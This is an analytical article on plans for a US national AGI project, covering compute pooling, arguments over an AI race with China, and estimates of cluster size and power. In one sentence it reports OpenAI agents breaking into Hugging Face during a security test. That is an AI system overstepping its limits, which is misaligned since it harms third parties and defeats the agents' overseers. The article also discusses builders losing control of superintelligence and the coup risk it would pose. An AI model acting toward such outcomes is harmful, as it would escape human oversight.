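# Securing and concentrating compute in plans for a national AGI project

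## What a national AGI project is and who has called for one

A national AGI project is a government-led or government-backed programme that pools national resources to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive tasks. The main advocates of such a project expect superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything, to follow soon after AGI. People in Silicon Valley talked about a national project for years before the idea reached Washington. Most of the public discussion now traces back to four publications from between June 2024 and July 2025: an essay by a former OpenAI researcher, a recommendation to the US Congress, an investigation by a security consultancy and an estimate by a research institute. Their purposes differ, but all four concern the United States and treat computing power as the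 resource that a government would have to gather and guard.

### Compute, clusters and weights

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. They count it in chips or in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Because chips differ in power, analysts often convert them to H100-equivalents. One unit is the power of one Nvidia H100, a chip made for AI data centres. A cluster is a large number of AI chips networked to work as one machine, in one data centre or several.

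To train a model, a program repeatedly runs text or other data through a network of adjustable numbers, measures the error in the output, and shifts each number slightly to reduce it. The final numbers are the model weights. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), the essay that made the national project a mainstream topic, describes a finished model as just "a large file on a computer". Much of the anxiety about theft arises because anyone who copies that file has the model, even though the cluster may fill several buildings and cost billions of dollars.

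Inference is running a trained model to answer a question or carry out a task. One answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but models produce a great many answers. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that Meta kept only about 45,000 of its 350,000 H100s in its largest training clusters and used the vast majority for inference. A national stock of chips therefore still matters after training ends, because it limits how many copies of a model can work at once.

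Large models need large clusters because a single chip would take far too long to train them. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100 chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and they assume that a real training run gets 40 percent of that. At that rate, one H100 would need about 1,700 years. Ten thousand, which is Aschenbrenner's estimate of the GPT-4 cluster in H100-equivalents, would need about two months. The chips all adjust the same weights and have to exchange results constantly, so the network between them matters, and developers have preferred to put them close together.

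Developers keep building larger clusters because more compute has so far improved models at a fairly predictable rate. Aschenbrenner estimates that training compute grows by half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, each year. If his trend continued to about 2030, a single cluster would contain 100 million H100-equivalents and draw 100 gigawatts (GW), more than a fifth of US electricity production. A gigawatt is a billion watts and the usual measure of a large data centre's size. Better algorithms also improve models, so analysts use the term effective compute for physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer's unpublished methods, known as algorithmic secrets, are therefore worth stealing too.

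AI policies can aim to limit compute or to accumulate it. Because chips are expensive, easy to count and made in few factories, a government can cap how much compute a developer uses in one training run or how much a foreign country may buy. In January 2025 the Biden administration capped chip exports to most countries, but its successor withdrew the caps. Other policies aim to give a country as much compute as possible. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has published a series of papers on how to build very large data centres securely in the United States. A government can also do both, accumulating chips at home while restricting a rival's supply. People disagree about whether to limit their own country's compute because some worry more about building AGI too fast, and others about someone else building it first.

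### Four publications

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information, after he wrote an internal memo criticising the company's security. In June 2024 he self-published the 165-page *Situational Awareness*. In one chapter, "The Project", he forecasts that some form of government AGI programme will exist by 2027 or 2028. In his scenario, the leading laboratories "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure location. He expects an arrangement like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between cloud companies, AI laboratories and the government. He does not expect literal nationalisation,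 with researchers on the military payroll, though he allows that it might happen. The joint venture would still be "functionally a project of the national security state".

He writes that the clusters must be located in America or in close democratic allies. He compares relying on foreign chip factories to relying on foreign uranium deposits, which he thinks a country can live with. He compares putting data centres abroad to building and storing nuclear bombs there.

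Aschenbrenner says twice that his main claim is descriptive, meaning that the project will happen whether or not anyone likes it. This is hard to accept entirely, because he also calls the project the only sane option and gives a section to why it is "the only way". He has a financial interest too, since he invests on the expectation that trillions of dollars will be spent on chips and power, as he predicted. By his own account in a Stanford Digital Economy Lab biography (2024), he went on to found an investment firm focused on AGI, and Fortune (2025) later profiled him as a hedge fund manager. Neither his advocacy nor his financial interest makes his forecast wrong.

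The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, dated 19 November 2024, recommends that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The proposal is listed first among the ten recommendations, out of 32, that the commissioners singled out as the most important. All twelve commissioners voted for the report as a whole. Congress created the commission in October 2000 to report each year on how trade with China affects national security, and its role is only advisory.

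One of the two actions the Commission recommends under the AGI heading is for Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with matching funding, for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies "and others". The pace and scale should fit the goal of US leadership in AGI. Congress usually votes money one year at a time, but a company building a power plant or a data centre wants a customer who can commit for longer.

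Congress should also direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX Rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". This is the higher of two ratings in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the rules that give government orders priority under the Defense Production Act (DPA). A supplier must fill DX orders before lower-rated orders, and both before ordinary commercial orders. For example, a manufacturer of electrical transformers would have to fill a DX-rated data centre's order before a local utility's, and before most of the Pentagon's own orders.

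The text is short for so large a proposal. It doesn't specify a budget, an agency to run the programme or an owner for what the programme would build, and "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" could cover almost anything from chips to cooling pumps. The Commission also defines AGI loosely, as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second phrase is closer to a description of superintelligence. (Some press accounts, including MeriTalk's, have "usurp" instead of "surpass".) The commissioners said the project was urgent because of China's rapid advances, and two of them, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, discussed the recommendation in an interview with Axios (2025) the following February.

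In April 2025, Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a consultancy that advises the US government on AI security, published *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), on how a government-backed project could succeed or fail. They had spent the previous twelve months on the question and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including laboratory researchers, intelligence professionals, constitutional lawyers and former special forces operators. Some of these specialists toured a working data centre with them to look for weak points. Harris and Harris write that superintelligence must be "built by, secured in, and controlled from America".

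The brothers decline to argue over the exact form of the project, but they would prefer that the Department of Energy supervise it at a high level and oversee security and the chain of command. Private laboratories would do the technical work, because most of the officials and specialists the brothers consulted, including people inside the government, doubted that the government could run such a project day to day. Much of their evidence is impossible for an outsider to check because many interviewees are anonymous and long passages of the published version are blacked out. They say that their advice to secure the data centres and laboratories holds even without a national project.

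The last of the four has a different character. Arden Berg, an economics undergraduate at the University of Chicago, and Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, published their study on 2 July 2025. They state that it is neither a policy recommendation nor a prediction. They wanted to know how much compute a national project could assemble, and concluded that it could bring a very large training run forward by about two years. To calculate anything they first had to say what an "AI Manhattan Project" is, and they settled on three features:

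1. The US government initiates it.
2. It consolidates private-sector AI resources, such as compute.
3. Total investment in compute reaches a share of US economic output similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at their peaks.

Berg and Ho deliberately leave open how secret the project would be and how far it would rely on private companies. Aschenbrenner's Project has all three features of their definition, and he forecasts total AI investment of a trillion dollars in 2027, about 3 percent of GDP. The Harrises would have the government coordinate the project and would concentrate private investment in it. Only the first feature is clearly present in the Commission's recommendation, because contracts with several leading companies would not necessarily pool their chips, and the recommendation has no budget to compare with Apollo's.

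The plans differ on ownership. The Commission would pay private companies under contract, Aschenbrenner expects a joint venture that the state effectively controls, and the Harrises want a public-private partnership under federal supervision. All three agree on building compute in the United States, securing it and keeping it there, though the Commission only implies this through its goal of American leadership.

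These four sources are not independent. The Harrises cite both Aschenbrenner and the Commission as signs that demand for a project is growing, and Berg and Ho open with the Commission's recommendation as a reason to take the possibility seriously. The idea also had some independent support inside the laboratories. The Harrises recall that almost a year before Aschenbrenner's essay, a researcher took one of them aside during a tour and asked them to recommend nationalising frontier research. The government has since launched the Genesis Mission, an AI-for-science programme across 15 federal agencies, and sped up permits for data centres. The White House lists both on its *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* page.

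### What they would copy from the Manhattan Project

The original Manhattan Project was the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. It appeals to these authors for its funding and its priority access to materials. Its spending peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP, which Aschenbrenner converts to about $100 billion a year today and Berg and Ho to $122 billion. For Apollo, Aschenbrenner again gives 0.4 percent, while Berg and Ho give 0.8, probably because they count all of NASA's spending. Berg and Ho also point out that the Manhattan Project's AAA priority rating let it force suppliers to meet its needs first. The Commission's DX rating is the modern counterpart.

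Another feature of a national project is central direction. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* points out that private firms did much of the work on uranium enrichment and, later, the lunar module, but followed plans and schedules that the government drew up. Aschenbrenner adds secrecy and isolation. He wants AGI researchers vetted, monitored and moved to a secure site, and he dwells on the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who begged his colleagues to stop publishing before most of them believed that a bomb was possible.

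Aschenbrenner treats other parts of the history as a warning. In the first years after Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in 1939, the official committee did very little. Enrico Fermi waited months to receive $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Aschenbrenner argues that if a government project is coming anyway, it should start early. He also would not repeat the wartime practice of keeping the project secret from Congress and even the vice president, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials.

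Other writers reject the Manhattan Project as a model. Fortune (2025) reported in March that Eric Schmidt (former head of Google), Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) and Dan Hendrycks (of the Center for AI Safety) had opposed a Manhattan-style push for AGI in a paper called *Superintelligence Strategy*. They fear that it would backfire, and prefer deterrence and international cooperation. Lawfare has published an argument that Apollo is a better template because it was broader and drew in more of society. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, objects to nuclear analogies in general and thinks they are misdirecting AI policy.

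When the Manhattan Project began in 1942, no company owned a uranium enrichment plant, so the government had to create the industry it then directed. A national AGI project would instead begin with clusters that already exist, and with investors who paid for them and expect a return. The Harrises note that the largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025 alone, most of it for AI.

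## The argument that a lead in compute buys time for safety

Aschenbrenner gives the fullest argument that a national project would make superintelligence safer. It has five steps:

1. The first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, probably even over a rival with nuclear weapons.
2. China will race for superintelligence once its leaders understand this.
3. A treaty cannot stop the race, because breaking out of it is easy and the country that breaks out may win everything.
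4. A coalition of democracies, led by the United States, therefore needs a long lead.
5. The coalition can spend part of its lead on safety and, once it is clearly going to win, offer China and other rivals a settlement.

Compute belongs to the fourth step: the American clusters would produce the lead, and tighter security at the laboratories would preserve it.

To support the first step, he cites the Gulf War. In 1991 an American-led coalition beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He thinks superintelligent researchers could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might be as decisive as the coalition's was. Such researchers might even find the submarines and mobile launchers that keep a nuclear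 deterrent safe from attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the political scientist James Fearon disagrees. Fearon thinks a nuclear power could take countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. In that case a country could come second and remain secure, and the rest of the argument would be much weaker.

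### Two years or two months

Aschenbrenner expects the greatest danger during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems do most of the research on their successors and improve faster than people can check them. A careful project in the lead might then delay for six months to make sure its systems are safe, or move a large share of its compute from making models more capable to alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their builders intend.

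A country with a two-month lead would be four months behind after a six-month delay, so Aschenbrenner expects it to rush through the intelligence explosion without stopping. A country that started two years ahead would still lead by 18 months after the same delay.

More compute also makes dangerous systems arrive sooner. If a national project gains its lead by training large models sooner, as Berg and Ho estimated it could, the months it later spends on safety are months that researchers would otherwise have had before those systems existed. Gaining a lead this way helps safety only if the later months are more useful to researchers than the earlier ones.

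There is a good case that extra time for safety work would be useful now. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then could not deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in instructive ways, and he thinks an extra year or two with them could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

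### Does more compute make a longer lead?

In May 2026, Anthropic's *2028* argued that a lead in compute buys time for safety. It said that a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and so find better algorithms, and that this advantage compounds as models take over more of the research. Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. It thought the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening export controls and stopping Chinese laboratories from training their models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic competes with those laboratories, so it would gain from both measures.

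So far, a large advantage in compute has produced only a short lead. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a study for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China but leads in research by only a few months. Anthropic attributes the short lead to smuggled chips, rented data centres abroad and copied model outputs. Theft of the best model's weights could erase the lead almost immediately.

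Parrack concludes that the United States should use its extra compute, rather than its lead time, for safety and security. A leading American laboratory has perhaps 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. If its methods were as good as its rival's, it could match the rival's pace with less than a third of its chips and devote the rest to that work. This would preserve its lead, whereas a six-month halt would shorten it by six months.

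The calculation is wrong if China puts all its chips into one project while American companies keep theirs separate, an objection Parrack also considers. Pooling the American chips in a national project would solve this problem. This seems a better safety argument for pooling than the hope of a two-year lead, because it relies on an advantage the United States already has.

### Would the leader spend it?

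In 2024 Aschenbrenner complained that no laboratory had shown much willingness to give up anything significant for safety. This is one reason he wants the government involved, since he expects it to provide a chain of command that can order a delay. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would. They write that the Trump administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. Its staff cuts in early 2025 dismissed most of the federal employees who worked on AI. Aschenbrenner says that the country will need a government project regardless of the administration, but whether anyone uses the lead for safety depends heavily on who is in office at the time.

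A leader may also be too afraid to wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two sides that undervalue the option to wait because each regards coming second as a threat to its existence. A rational player in this model prefers some chance of controlling the outcome to certain helplessness. A two-year lead would calm that fear only if the leader could be sure of it, and the leader cannot see what its rival's laboratories are doing.

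AI companies now say they would slow down. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a slowdown in September 2026, two months after a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a security test. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported him, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). But Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party (Bauschard, *The Race to What?*, 2026).

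Amodei would like an extra year or two, but in May his own company put the lead at "at least several months". To get the time he wants, the United States would have to lengthen its lead first, persuade China to slow down too, or use its spare compute as Parrack suggests. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), combines the first two through continued export controls and talks with China on safety. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Amodei also considers the American advantage large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and he agrees.

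There is less evidence of companies giving up a lead. In September Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, but a limit on speed would need the agreement of other companies and the government. Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that it sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it does not. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why anyone should trust the self-restraint of the company that is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. By Parrack's account, OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. Aschenbrenner's plan requires a laboratory to stop before an accident, and these delays show only that one will stop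 afterwards.

A company that slows down alone loses its lead to the next American company. A single national project would not have that problem, and could in principle use the country's whole lead over foreign rivals for safety work.

### Would rivals believe the offer?

Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and a ban on building its own superintelligence. He models this on nuclear non-proliferation, in which countries that gave up the bomb received help with civilian nuclear power.

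China would have little reason to believe the promise. According to the first step of the argument, the United States would soon be able to destroy China's armed forces with little harm to itself, and nothing would then make it keep the promise. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear how the plan was supposed to work. They think Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China would not start a war beforehand, and that the United States could afterwards either intimidate China's government or overthrow it without unacceptable harm. They mention a suggestion that advanced AI might help states make binding commitments, which would solve the problem, but nobody has yet shown how.

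The nuclear precedent is weaker than it looks. In 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it proposed putting atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union refused. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, after the Soviet Union had built a large arsenal, which the treaty let it keep. Aschenbrenner's settlement would require much more of China than the treaty required of the Soviet Union.

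A lead may still help with smaller requests, such as asking China to share test results or report accidents, which do not require it to stake its survival on an American promise. Anthropic expects talks with China on AI safety to go best while the United States has a large advantage in capability.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) grant the argument's premises that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. They argue that such governments should be very unwilling to race.

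If Chinese spies can get into an American project that is pulling ahead, China keeps pace and the lead disappears. If they can't, China faces a rival that is about to make its nuclear deterrent useless, and it has a reason to attack the project first. Katzke and Futerman see three reasons China might not attack. Its leaders might not have understood what superintelligence means, but then the United States has nobody to race against. The project might stay secret, which Katzke and Futerman think is unlikely because it needs so much power and so many chips. Or China might hold back because it expects to win, but that requires a close race, in which the Americans have no time to spare for safety. A lead that gave the United States time for safety work would therefore also provoke an attack.

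If the project survives, its builders may lose control of what they have built. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is. They point out that superintelligence could give one country a decisive advantage only if capabilities jumped very quickly, because rivals would otherwise have time to catch up or intervene. A quick jump also gives researchers the least time to develop methods of control.

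Even a controlled superintelligence would be dangerous within the United States, because the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over other Americans that the country had over China. A coup would become much easier. Aschenbrenner wants to save liberal democracy from authoritarian rule, but a race means building the system fast, in secret and without asking the public.

War is the least certain step here. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, and they suspect that many leaders will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack is more likely if one side can see that the other's systems are already in an intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner could also reply that China's leaders will understand the stakes later, perhaps too late, and that the United States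 should build its lead before then. But he acknowledges the danger, writing that the incentives for first strikes will at first be "tremendous".

### The dispute over treaties

Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that a government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will also see its military value, so it will have as much reason to cheat on a treaty as to sign one. Arms control worked in the 1980s because the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so a few more built in secret would have changed nothing. If no country had nuclear weapons, the first to cheat would have the only ones. He thinks AI resembles that situation because a lead of a few months might be decisive.

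This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to race only if the other will. They illustrate it with made-up payoffs, given here with the American one first:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

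(Their own table has the 2 and the 0 the other way round. Read in the usual order, it would make holding back the best choice in every case, which contradicts their text.)

Let *p* be the probability that China holds back. The United States can expect a payoff of 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. Holding back is better when *p* is above one in nine. This is why Katzke and Futerman say inspection could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

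This result depends on the value of racing alone, set here at 2. If it rises above 10, racing becomes the better choice at any *p*, and the game is again Aschenbrenner's prisoner's dilemma. He rates a lone American victory highly because he expects a long lead to make it fairly safe. Katzke and Futerman rate it low because of the risks of war, loss of control and a coup. A government might also rate victory higher than its citizens would, because it would hold the resulting power.

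The two sides also disagree about how easily a country could cheat. Katzke and Futerman expect satellites to spot the enormous data centres a superintelligence project needs, and whistleblowers, auditors and controls built into chips to provide further checks. They think inspectors could tell such a project from ordinary commercial AI, but that was easier to believe in 2024. Amodei now describes companies across the industry using AI to help build its successors. These companies also sell chatbots and coding tools, so an inspector looking for a separate superintelligence project might not find one. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run.

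Secrecy makes agreement harder still. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that can each choose any speed from a pause to a flat-out race. They find it easier to go slowly when safety research advances quickly, when the hazard is high, and when they care more about the future. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) surveys such work and adds that low risk keeps firms racing indefinitely and that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. A secret project of the kind Aschenbrenner wants would hide its capabilities from the government it later hoped to make a deal with.

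### If only one country holds back

The best reply to *The Manhattan Trap* is that the other side may race anyway, in which case the country that held back will lose the race. Leavy (2026) makes this charge in the title of *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Even Bauschard, a critic of racing, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

Katzke and Futerman show how a rational government could reach this view. Suppose that the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't, and it regards a Chinese victory as no better than extinction. It will go ahead unless an agreement brings the Chinese risk below 10 percent. A lead could give it time to reduce the risk of losing control. If six months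 of extra research cut that risk to 5 percent, the case for going ahead would be stronger. But the example leaves out the chance of war, and a government that thought a Chinese victory bad but survivable would accept a much weaker agreement.

Supporters of a race must therefore assume that China is racing or soon will be, that its victory would be close to the worst possible outcome, and that an American project can win without causing a war. Rendall and colleagues dispute the first assumption. They see no secrecy like that of the nuclear arms race and no clear public signs that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they warn that American talk of a race could push China into one. Anthropic calls the Chinese Communist Party "highly motivated" to lead in AI and cites tens of billions of dollars of state investment. Spending on chips and models fits either view, because a country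 that wasn't racing to superintelligence would still want them for its factories and army.

Those who want the United States to hold back must assume that China would also hold back if it could trust the United States, and that each country could catch the other cheating in time to respond. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest alone could bring countries to a moratorium. In *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), Katzke and Futerman again urged the two governments to recognise a common interest, and noted that the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years.

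The United States and China have begun to talk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the American side at a meeting in September 2026. Before the meeting, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged both countries to discuss slowing AI development but did not expect a treaty. The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends using the talks to draw up common guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement.

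## How large a cluster a national project could assemble

Any lead a national project gained through compute would depend on how many chips it could run at once. Aschenbrenner projected the size of the largest training cluster by starting from GPT-4's 10,000 H100-equivalents in 2022 and multiplying by ten every two years. He assumed each H100-equivalent would need one kilowatt of electricity, including cooling and networking.

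| Year | Aschenbrenner's projection | Largest known site |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 million H100-equivalents, 1 GW | 1.475 million, 1.25 GW |
| 2028 | 10 million, 10 GW | 5.1 million, 1.75 GW (planned) |
| 2030 | 100 million, 100 GW | none yet |

Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2026 was a good one. Epoch AI estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company disclosures, and in late 2026 the largest it tracks is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The 1.25 GW in the table covers only the computing hardware, and cooling and other overheads typically add 20 to 50 percent. OpenAI's site at Abilene in Texas has 1.02 million H100-equivalents, and Anthropic's at New Carlisle in Indiana has 818,000. Meta and Microsoft each have a site of about 770,000. The costs also match Aschenbrenner's forecast of tens of billions of dollars. Epoch AI's *AI data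 centers updates* puts Abilene at $31.2 billion and New Carlisle at $39.3 billion.

Large AI data centers grow fast. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, workers began clearing land for the site in February 2025, the first 278,000 H100-equivalents were running by October, and the site passed a million in June 2026.

The comparison makes the forecast look slightly better than it was, because Aschenbrenner was projecting training clusters and Epoch AI measures data centres. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding-tool maker Cursor, so the largest group of chips working on a single model is probably smaller than the whole site.

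The 2028 projection looks less secure. Epoch AI estimates that the record for the largest site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, almost exactly Aschenbrenner's rate. But it expected nothing much larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027, and in October 2026 it cut its projection for one of the next record holders, in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.3 million. The planned site in the table, from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, should have about half of Aschenbrenner's 10 million at the end of 2028. Someone still has time to build a larger one, since the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. SpaceXAI may also move faster than Epoch AI expects. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, reported that the company was on course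 to have about 1.44 million chips in operation, and each of Nvidia's newest chips counts as roughly 2.5 H100s.

Aschenbrenner's power figures for 2028 now look much too high for the compute they were meant to support. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists the New Mexico site at 1.75 GW, or about a third of a kilowatt per H100-equivalent. At that rate, 10 million H100-equivalents would need 3.4 GW plus cooling. He had allowed for more efficient chips, but he thought developers would use them to get more compute from the same power. The plans known so far use less power and get less compute.

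A cluster of 100 million chips in 2030 would be five times as large as all the AI chips sold worldwide through 2025. That is possible if the world's stock keeps tripling every year, as it did in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that such growth can last. If the leading laboratories came to use most of the world's compute and still wanted to quadruple their own each year, annual investment would have to more than double every year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. The world could afford this only if AI were already speeding up growth across the whole economy.

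### What an Apollo-sized budget would buy

Berg and Ho began with a budget instead of a trend. They assumed that the United States would spend $244 billion a year on the project for three years, the same share of GDP that NASA received at the peak of Apollo. They then calculated the largest training run that money could buy by the end of 2027.

| Step | Running result |
|---|---|
| $244 billion a year for three years, with each dollar buying 30 percent more compute every year | equivalent to $974 billion at first-year prices |
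| 80 percent of it goes on hardware | $779 billion |
| Each dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second | 1.7 × 10²² operations a second |
| The chips run for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds | 1.5 × 10²⁹ operations |
| Training uses 40 percent of the theoretical maximum | 5.9 × 10²⁸ |
| Chips do twice as many operations with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones | 1.2 × 10²⁹ |

The third line prices an H100 at about $45,000, and the result there equals some 17 million H100s. The last line makes the comparison with older models a little generous, because 8-bit numbers are less precise. Even so, 1.2 × 10²⁹ is about 5,700 times the compute of GPT-4, which Berg and Ho round up to 10,000. It is 240 times that of Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch AI knows of, at 5 × 10²⁶. (Laboratories disclose less than they used to, so there may have been larger ones.)

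The prices assumed in the calculation have remained roughly accurate. With other costs included, they imply an average of about $42,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with the $32,000 implied by Epoch AI's August estimate for Colossus 2. At the lower price, the same budget would pay for a training run of about 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

The timing is more doubtful. Berg and Ho were writing in July 2025, and a 100-day training run that finishes at the end of 2027 would have to start that September. A project would therefore have had little more than two years to spend three years of funding. If it used only the chips bought with the first two years of funding, the total would fall to 6.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

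### The second route

Berg and Ho also estimated how many chips the country would have anyway. They multiplied Nvidia's data centre revenue by the American share of the world's AI compute and subtracted depreciation, which gave $99 billion of useful hardware in mid-2025. They then projected the revenue forward, which added about $230 billion a year. The total came to 27 million H100-equivalents, and a project that used all of them for 100 days could do about 3 × 10²⁹ floating-point operations.

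The summary at the top of their post, however, gives 2 × 10²⁹, which is right. An H100 can do 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. Multiplying that by 27 million chips, 40 percent utilisation and 8.64 million seconds gives 1.8 × 10²⁹. Reaching 3 × 10²⁹ would require 65 percent utilisation, which is not among their assumptions. The difference equals only about four months of growth if the largest training runs grow fourfold each year.

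Their claim that a project would bring such a run forward by two years depends more on that growth rate. If the largest training run grows fourfold a year from Grok 4 (July 2025), the industry would reach 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in mid-2029 and 1.8 × 10²⁹ that autumn. A project that reached those levels by the end of 2027 would be 18 to 21 months ahead. But Epoch AI's central estimate of growth since 2020 is fivefold a year, which would cut the lead to 11 to 14 months. "One to two years" would be a fairer summary.

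Since then the industry has grown faster than Berg and Ho expected. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the large technology companies spent $156.1 billion on capital investments in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, they spend an Apollo-sized annual budget in about five months. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they keep that share and the world's working stock triples again in 2026, they will have about 34 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year. Berg and Ho expected the whole country to have 27 million in late 2027, so these five companies would pass that figure a year early, without a national project.

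### Does the power estimate hold?

Berg and Ho calculate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 GW. They conclude that electricity would limit a national project less than chips would, even if the project put all its chips at one site. The 7.4 GW estimate seems too low by a factor of 2.5.

Berg and Ho start with a server of eight H100s that needs 10,200 watts, or 1,275 per chip. Adding ten percent for cooling and other overheads brings this to about 1,400 watts per chip, so 27 million chips would need 38 GW. Newer chips need less power for the same computing capacity, and Berg and Ho assume that efficiency improves by 40 percent a year. If the H100 server is typical of 2024 and the project buys its chips over the following three years in the proportions of the first calculation, the average H100-equivalent needs half as much power as a real H100, and the total falls to 19 GW. Multiplying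 by 0.4 gives 7.6 GW, which is almost exactly their figure, and they list "utilization of 0.4" among the assumptions behind it. Without that step, the average chip would have to be five times as efficient as an H100 to match their figure, which would take nearly five years at their assumed rate of improvement.

Multiplying a cluster's power capacity by its utilisation understates the power it needs. Utilisation measures the share of a chip's possible operations that go into training, and a chip at 40 percent still draws much of its full power while it moves data or waits for results from other chips. Epoch AI says that AI data centres use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, and the builder has to provide for the peak in any case. Dividing 7.4 GW by 0.4 to remove the utilisation factor gives a capacity of 18.5 GW, of which the project would draw 11 to 15 GW on average. The 99 AI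 data centres in Epoch AI's database have a combined capacity of 20.4 GW.

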